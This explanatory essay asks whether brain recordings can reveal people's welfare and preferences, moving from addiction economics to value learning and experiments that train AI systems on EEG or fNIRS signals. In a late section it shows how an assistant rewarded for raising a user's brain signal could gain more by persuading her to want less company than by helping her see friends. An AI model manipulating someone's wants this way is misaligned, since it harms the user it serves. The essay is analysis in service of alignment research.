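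Failed attempts to quit are harder for the rational view to explain. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to stop completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. Someone who plans correctly for every situation shouldn't so often fail to follow the plan. Addicts in the middle of a craving also benefit from reminders of consequences they already know about. The reminders give them no new information, which suggests a lapse of attention.

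Redish proposes a test based on prices. In the model, demand for a drug becomes less sensitive to price the more someone uses it. Redish takes the rational theory to predict that demand for drugs is as sensitive to price as demand for other rewards. In one simulation, as cost rose, purchases of the natural reward fell about twice as steeply as purchases of the drug. Such a pattern in real addicts would count against that version of the rational theory, but it wouldn't show that they were making mistakes, since people with diabetes rightly buy insulin at almost any price.

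### Zhu's checklist

Judging someone's choice from a brain recording therefore takes several steps, which *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* (Zhu, 2025) tries to keep separate. Louis Zhu, a student at University College London, distinguishes neural data, a computational model of how people decide, and a welfare criterion. For Dana, the data might be a rise in dopamine, the model might treat that rise as a prediction error, and the criterion might be that her morning preferences determine what is good for her.

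Zhu sets four conditions for using neural data to judge welfare. The recordings must be valid measures of something in the model, across different tasks and people. Researchers must rule out rival models that would lead to other conclusions about welfare, or admit that they can't. They must state and defend their welfare criterion. And they must explain how a policy would use the evidence, including whether it is fair to classify people by their brains. The paper turns these into a six-step checklist:

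1. Define the welfare criterion and justify it.
2. Specify the model of how people learn and decide.
3. Show that the neural signals measure particular quantities in the model.
4. Consider other models that fit the same data.
5. Find where people's choices depart from the welfare criterion, and use neural evidence to explain why.
6. Explain how the policy would work, including its effects on fairness and privacy.

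Much of this checklist is already in Bernheim, who asked researchers to state the assumptions that connect their data to well-being. The fourth step is a version of the identification problem. Zhu's main additions are the third step, which would have exposed the weak human evidence for the addiction model, and the sixth, which matters to anyone writing a law. The order is useful because researchers who have to choose a welfare criterion first can't pick whichever one suits their scans. But the checklist doesn't set a standard for passing any step, so two careful researchers could complete it for the same addiction policy and disagree about whether the evidence was good enough.

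Zhu's own treatment of addiction also loses an important part of Bernheim and Rangel's argument. It represents a choice as

λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the long run, and cues make λ smaller. Zhu says openly that treating the long-run side as the person's true interest is a moral choice. Bernheim and Rangel had tried to avoid making that choice by arguing that the addict has a fact wrong.

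### Does "mistake" already assume what she should want?

The objection to the whole approach is that nobody can call a brain process a malfunction without first deciding what it ought to do. A rise in Dana's dopamine when she sees a bar is an error if she ought to stay sober, but good preparation if she ought to enjoy the evening. If the objection is right, anyone who calls the scan evidence of a malfunction is only giving a scientific name to a judgement someone has already made.

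Bernheim and Rangel would reply that we can identify errors about facts without any view of what people should want. The blind man didn't know what the written description said, and this is true whether or not A is good for him. The reply works well for him but less well for Dana, because we have to ask what her inflated forecast is about. If it is about how pleasant the wine will be, the error matters only if she is drinking for pleasure. She might be drinking mainly to feel part of the group, and would then choose the wine even with a perfect forecast. To call her choice misinformed, we need evidence that correcting the error would change it, which is still much less than a theory of what she should want.

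Impatience shows where the reply runs out. Suppose Emma can watch another episode at 11 p.m., which would give her 10 units of pleasure and cost her 15 in tiredness the next day. She gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now:

at 11 p.m.: 10 − ½ × 15 = 2.5, so she watches

the day before: ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −2.5, so she plans to sleep

Emma knows how good the episode will be and how tired she will feel, so neither choice can be dismissed on the grounds that she misread the facts. Some people would side with her plan because she made it calmly. Others would side with her choice at 11 p.m. because they think people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't resolve this disagreement, and their rule ranks neither option above the other.

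We could ask Emma which of her two choices should count, but she would have to answer at some particular time. If she answers the day before, she is still choosing in advance, and whether to trust choices made in advance is the point in dispute. Counting how often she favors each option doesn't help much either. On any earlier day she would plan to sleep, but she may actually face the choice most often at 11 p.m.

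A scan might show more activity at 11 p.m. in areas linked to reward, or less in areas linked to self-control. Either finding would help explain why Emma changes her mind, but someone would still have to decide that the self-controlled choice is the better guide to her welfare. The same is true of Dana if Berridge and Aldridge are right about craving, because that would make her case much closer to Emma's than to the blind man's.

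### Who decides which choices count?

The worry about paternalism is that whoever decides which choices are suspect can control the conclusion. An official who dislikes drinking could declare choices made in bars suspect, then choices made when people are tired or lonely, until only the sober ones are left. Zhu warns that brain images could give such judgements scientific authority.

Bernheim and Rangel's method partly protects against this. It must rely on at least some of the person's choices, and it can't contradict any that are unanimous. If Dana chose wine in the morning as well as at the bar, the method would still rank wine as better for her, no matter how inflated her forecasts were. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest that when a classification is in doubt, economists should check whether the conclusion changes when they put the discarded choices back. In Dana's case it does, because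 the rule no longer ranks soft drinks above wine.

The protection fails when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with young children or people with advanced dementia. Bernheim and Rangel accept some paternalism here. They suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose decision-making is intact, but this can go wrong if the person's feelings are unusual. Someone paralysed by panic attacks may need relief that a calm person wouldn't choose. They would then study how other people's choices depend on their feelings, and predict what someone with sound judgement would choose if she felt that panic.

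In the 2002 model of addiction, people in the hot mode take the drug whatever it costs, so a tax takes their money without stopping them. Partly for this reason, subsidising a drug that people use too much can be better in the model than taxing it, and in the same circumstances a ban can also be better than a tax. These are bold conclusions to base on a simple assumption about how people behave near cues.

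A milder policy is to help people commit in advance. Dana could act on her morning preference for soft drinks by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes people very ill if they drink alcohol. This still puts one of her choices above another, but she decides which. A ban would also stop people who want in the morning to drink wine at the bar later, and still want it when they get there. An official can't identify those people from research on how alcohol affects the average drinker's brain, but might by asking them in the morning.

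## Could an AI system learn what people want from brain signals?

An AI assistant that chose someone's meals, messages and music all day would have to act on more preferences than she has time to state. With value learning, it would infer the rest, usually from her behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. Copying her behaviour would be simpler, but a program that copied her driving would repeat her mistakes and would have nothing to copy on a road she had never driven.

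### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this search has no unique answer. To explain behaviour, a program needs both a reward function and a planner, their name for whatever turns a person's wants into actions:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

The program observes only the behaviour. Suppose Fay always takes tea rather than coffee from the machine at work. At least three explanations fit:

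| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How Fay chooses | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the drink with the highest reward | Tea |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

Watching Fay for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations always make the same prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the program can already predict what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits her behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner.

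When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Changing "highest" to "lowest" and reversing the signs of the rewards takes only a few extra characters, so the explanation in which Fay hates tea is almost as simple as the one in which she likes it.

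The true explanation may also be longer than the silly ones, because people's mistakes are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful account of Fay would need to include how much each such bias affects her choices, while the explanation with zero rewards only needs to list what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the true explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture.

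Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we are confident Fay doesn't hate tea because we make "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People mostly share these assumptions, but a program can't learn them from observation alone, so engineers have to build them in.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes one such assumption. The program would favour explanations in which people are fairly capable and have simple wants, and put odd behaviour down to limited ability rather than strange wants. This would rule out the explanation that Fay always picks what she likes least. The assumption is less helpful if she stays up late every night and is tired at work. A program that gives a lot of weight to her ability will conclude that she values the late nights more than the sleep, while one that gives it less weight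 may conclude that she is failing to do what she wants. The paper proposes finding the right balance by seeing what works, but to judge what works for Fay, someone has to know what she wants.

### Would a brain signal break the tie?

Suppose a scanner shows that certain neurons of Fay's fire at 40 spikes per second when she looks at tea and 20 when she looks at coffee. If she likes tea, this rule fits the recordings:

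firing = 30 + 10 × reward

If she hates it, so does this one:

firing = 30 − 10 × reward

With a reward of −1 for tea, the second rule also gives 40. The recordings show that Fay takes whichever drink makes these neurons fire more, but they don't show whether the neurons register how good a drink is or how bad it is.

To break the tie, we have to assume that more firing means more of what she wants. Researchers usually defend this assumption by pointing out that people choose the options with higher readings, but that defence works only if people choose what they want. If we could assume that, we would have known from Fay's choices that she likes tea, without scanning her. The same problem arises with single neurons in monkeys, because experimenters use the animals' choices to tell which neurons fire more as value rises and which fire less. Bernheim's identification argument led to a similar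 conclusion about welfare.

A signal can still be useful if we assume that Fay mostly takes what she wants and that her neurons keep the same relation to her wants from day to day. If she takes coffee one morning while the neurons respond more to tea, she may have pressed the wrong button. The signal would help less with her late nights, just as a scan couldn't settle whether Emma should watch another episode.

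### Where in the brain would the values be?

Some writers on AI hoped that neuroscience would show which brain activity to trust. In 2011 Muehlhauser worried about a more basic obstacle, that people may not want states of the world at all. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, only 22% did.

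Muehlhauser connected this to the way neurons respond. Sunlight can be a million times brighter than the light in a room, but a green shirt looks the same in both because the eye adjusts to the light and discards its absolute brightness. Value neurons also respond relative to a reference point. If the brain has no record of absolute amounts, Muehlhauser asked, in what sense do people want one objective state of affairs rather than another? An AI system meant to extrapolate human values would then have nothing definite to start from.

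Readers objected that people can want things they don't sense directly. One pointed out that someone can care whether she has $2 or $2 million in the bank even though no nerve connects her to the bank's computers. Another noted that we can see the colour of a shirt because the brain ignores the brightness of the light, so discarding information can help the brain keep track of what matters. Muehlhauser answered that he was describing the limits of one mechanism, and he changed his post to call the finding a constraint on theories of human values instead of a problem for them.

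A person can want something definite, such as a particular bank balance, even if the neurons involved respond only to changes in it. But a machine that reads those neurons needs the reference point to work out what the person wants, and context normalization makes the reference point hard to determine.

In a later post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser suggested that people might have coherent values that their choices hide. The post draws on a theory in which three systems in the brain value options separately and all influence the choice:

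- The model-based system imagines where each action would lead and how good the result would be.
- The model-free system repeats whatever has paid off before. An animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese will keep pressing it after someone poisons the cheese.
- The Pavlovian system approaches or avoids certain things automatically. Animals move towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to retreat as they approach.

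Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his own values and reject the output of the other two systems as crude shortcuts. If so, an AI system could ignore much of the inconsistency in people's behavior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, was suspicious of such a convenient answer. He imagined someone jumping up to say, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" If a father's affection for his crying child works mainly through habit and reflex, a system that kept only his planned values would discard it. A commenter added that evolution had acted only on what the three systems produce together, so there is no particular reason to trust one of them alone. Muehlhauser himself wrote that nobody knew whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

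In the poisoned cheese example, the model-based system seems the obvious one to trust because the habit depends on a fact that is no longer true. In the father's case, nobody has made a factual mistake. Trusting his planning system would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, even if a scanner could separate the three systems perfectly.

### Values as feelings about concepts

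Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that machines shouldn't learn a ranking of options, because a ranking leaves out why people prefer what they do. In one test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know they will get the one they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five and get the two. A program that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

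A ranking also provides little information about situations that nobody has faced. Under American law, landowners used to control the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because it took little away from landowners and made air travel possible. A program couldn't have inferred this if its only data was that people wanted ownership to extend upwards forever, without their reasons for wanting it.

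Sotala proposes that a person's values are concepts she has come to care about for their own sake because they cover situations in which she was rewarded. Each concept carries a positive or negative feeling that reflects how much reward her brain expects from such situations. An AI system learning her values would first learn what she finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how she would rank new outcomes. Sotala bases the map mainly on liking and leaves out things people want without liking, because those seem closer to compulsions. Sotala calls this a conjecture and says the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

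The theory gives a machine more information than a list of choices would, but a map of someone's feelings can also contain mistakes. Sotala describes how someone who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where friends might invite her to one. We would expect feelings to spread to related situations in this way if they store expected reward. But a machine that followed the map would help her avoid her friends, when she might much rather get over her fear.

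### Where does the reward come from?

Sotala's value learner starts from the sources of a person's reward. These are easy to find in a video game, because the program awards points. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that the natural world has no such points, a problem they call the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out for itself how rewarding they are.

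They suggest that people carry setpoints, or desired levels, for many things, from food and warmth to money and moral worth, and that reward is a fall in the overall distance between where someone is and where she wants to be. Suppose Fay is 4 units short of the company she wants and 3 units short of the money. In one version of the theory, the distance works like a straight line on a map:

distance = √(4² + 3²) = 5

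An evening with friends that ends her shortage of company would leave a distance of 3, so its reward is 2. A shift of overtime that ends her shortage of money would leave a distance of 4, so its reward is 1. If she has already seen plenty of friends this week, only the shortage of money remains. The overtime then has a reward of 3, and the evening has none.

If this is right, a machine that recorded a reward of 2 when Fay spent an evening with friends last week would have learned only how rewarding the evening was given her state at the time. To predict what she wants next, it needs her setpoints and her current position. Laboratory experiments can hide this difficulty. A thirsty monkey working for water has only one shortage that matters, and researchers usually end the session when it has drunk enough, so the reward looks like a fixed property of the water.

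### What experiments with brain feedback have done

The experiments so far have been much more modest than these theories. Most use a single kind of response to help a program with one task.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reading a preference. The researchers want to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with the motor disease ALS. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 computer-generated images with the text prompts that produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with each one. The best decoder predicted the answer correctly 80.7% of the time from EEG recorded shortly before the press.

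This figure may be optimistic. The researchers asked for each rating twice and discarded trials in which people changed their minds, so the remaining trials mainly involved clear opinions. They also used the button press to find the right two seconds of EEG, and many of the intended users couldn't press a button.

The full system keeps an image if the decoder predicts that the user is satisfied with it. Otherwise, a language model rewrites the prompt and the system tries again. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised people's satisfaction on average. Suppose the decoder correctly classifies 80% of the images a user likes and 80% of those she doesn't, and each image has a 30% chance of pleasing her. It will then accept 24% of images correctly and 14% by mistake, so she will like about 63% of the accepted images, compared with 30% without the decoder. But if she could press a button to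 reject an image, the system could keep trying until she liked one, so the decoder is mainly useful for people who can't.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared brain signals with ratings in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator while the car ahead braked without warning. The researchers measured the P3, a rise in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event, and trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether the P3 would be strong. The network was right 82% of the time. They then used its predictions as part of the reward for training a simulated self-driving car, so nobody had to wear electrodes during that training.

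For comparison, they trained another car with a reward model based on 2,000 choices between pairs of video clips, which took three people about ten hours. They scored each car out of 100 for completing its route without collisions:

| Training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| No human feedback | 16 | 45 |
| Ratings of clips | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

For emergency braking, the improvement over a car trained without human feedback is large. The smaller advantage over ratings could be due to chance, since the researchers trained each kind of car only five times and the scores varied widely.

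The P3 signals surprise and effort rather than value. Zhuang and colleagues gave it a weight of −1 in the reward, so they assumed that a good drive contains few such moments. That assumption is sensible for a commuter, but someone playing a racing game may want those moments. The recordings are the same kind of evidence in both cases, and the researchers chose the negative weight.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, analysed brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm during attempts to pick up a cube. The recordings were made with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the front of the brain to track blood oxygen. The researchers used a decoder to estimate from the recordings whether the arm was doing well,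 then used these estimates in training a new robot.

The effect depended on how the researchers used the signal. Adding it to the robot's reward made almost no difference. The robot learned faster when they added it to the Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. This advantage shrank when they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so the signal probably caused it. They did not compare the signal with buttons or ratings.

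The labels for good and bad moves used to train their decoder came from programs that already did the task nearly perfectly, not from people's opinions of the robot. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that people may have judged the robot differently. If a volunteer preferred a slow, gentle robot to a fast one, the training would treat this preference as noise. The experiment is therefore evidence that brain signals can carry information about performance on a task, but the researchers had to supply the goal.

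The recordings came from a dataset that the same laboratory described in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025). It covers 25 people and three tasks, including the game Flappy Bird. Decoders reached an average F1 score of 67% when they sorted moves into two classes and 46% when they used three. (The F1 score is 100% when a decoder finds every case of a class and raises no false alarms.) Decoders trained on other people did worse on a new person, but improved after a little training on that person's data.

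### When the signal counts for too much

Most earlier experiments used error-related potentials, which are changes in EEG when someone notices a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that these signals occur automatically, so a person can give feedback without stopping to rate anything. Early systems mostly used them only to detect errors in tasks such as moving around a grid, and many needed calibrating for each user.

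Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried a harder task, in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to move an object past obstacles. They used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody watched this arm as it learned. If p is the decoder's estimate of the chance that a person would see the latest move as a mistake, the arm's reward was

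task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α sets how much the brain signal counts:

| α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate amount of brain feedback seems to have helped, although success varied so much that the exact figures are uncertain. With α at 0.5, the arm succeeded less often than with no brain signal. It also had the fewest collisions, and Kim and colleagues think it had become too cautious. Moving very little would reduce the number of actions that look like mistakes.

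Functional MRI has played little part in this work. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) cites research that used brain data to improve image recognition, but says that training AI systems on higher brain functions remains largely unexplored. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which brain recordings would supplement the ratings that developers use to train large AI models. Donoso argues that everything people write or rate comes from brain activity, so that activity must contain information that the ratings leave out.

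Adding brain recordings to people's ratings very likely provides extra information, but that information could be about cravings, boredom or the brightness of the screen as well as about what people want. Donoso's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. To support the proposal, researchers would have to show, using evidence other than the recordings, that adding recordings to ratings gives people answers they prefer.

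### The signal as evidence and the signal as the goal

An AI system can use a brain signal in two very different ways. It can treat the signal as one noisy piece of evidence about what someone wants, or it can try to make the signal as high as possible.

Suppose an assistant thinks, from Fay's past choices, that there is a 70% chance she wants tea this morning. A brain reading that is right 80% of the time indicates coffee. Combining the two lowers the chance of tea to

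(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

The assistant is now unsure, so it asks Fay. If she says tea, and her answers are right 95% of the time, the chance that she wants tea rises to about 92%. The assistant can also discount a brain reading when it knows of another cause. For instance, if the coffee has an expensive label, the wine experiments are a reason to give the high reading less weight. The 92% calculation treats the kinds of evidence as independent, and it still needs an assumption about how each one relates to what Fay wants. But if one kind of evidence is mistaken, the others can correct it.

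An assistant that is rewarded for raising the signal has no reason to discount anything. It may also gain by changing Fay. Suppose she sees friends for two hours a week and would like ten, and suppose her signal rises as this gap closes, in line with Juechems and Summerfield's theory. The assistant can help her arrange to see people, or it can gradually persuade her that friends are more trouble than they are worth:

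| | Hours she has | Hours she wants | Gap | Rise in signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 10 | 8 | – |
| The assistant helps her see friends | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| The assistant persuades her to want less | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Persuading Fay produces more than twice as much reward as helping her see friends, although it leaves her as alone as before. An assistant that used the signal only as evidence would have learned from it that she wants ten hours. It would help her see friends, because that would leave her five hours short of ten, while persuading her would leave her eight hours short.

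This can happen even with an accurate scanner. In the example, the signal measures the gap perfectly before and after the change. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. By this definition, persuading Fay is manipulation if we use her present wants but not if we use her later ones. The same difficulty arises with the artist who might become a banker.

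Sotala proposes asking whether the person would approve of the change, based on their existing values. The assistant couldn't rewrite Fay's wants if she would object now, but it could help her become happier alone if she hoped for that. This is a good rule for a single large change, but it is easier to get around in small steps. Fay might agree this week to want nine hours instead of ten, and next week, when she is slightly less sociable, she might agree to eight. To prevent this, the assistant would have to keep checking changes against her original values, and then it might refuse a change that she had sensibly come to want for other reasons.

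None of the recent experiments could have shown a system learning to change people. The robots and cars learned from old recordings or from a network's predictions, so they had no one to influence. Zhang and colleagues' system responded to a person in real time, but it only decided whether to try another image, and its models did not learn from her reactions.

### The comparison with language models

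Developers already train language models on a stand-in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a target to maximise, as a brain signal would be, and they too can fail to match what people want.

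*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies reward models that learn from implicit feedback, which people give through their behaviour rather than through ratings. This feedback is cheaper to collect than ratings, but it can misrepresent people's preferences, and a language model trained on the reward model's scores then learns the wrong things. The paper proposes a statistical correction and reports that it makes reward models more accurate. Brain signals are also implicit feedback, so a reward model trained on them could need corrections too, including for context and expectation.

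Zhu argues more generally that, in such training, developers often let a system's internal reward stand in for its users' welfare without giving a moral argument for doing so. This applies to ratings as much as to brain signals. But the effort that makes ratings slow and expensive to collect also gives them one advantage. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer can stop, decide it was bad advice, and give it a low rating, whereas an involuntary signal would record that she enjoyed it.
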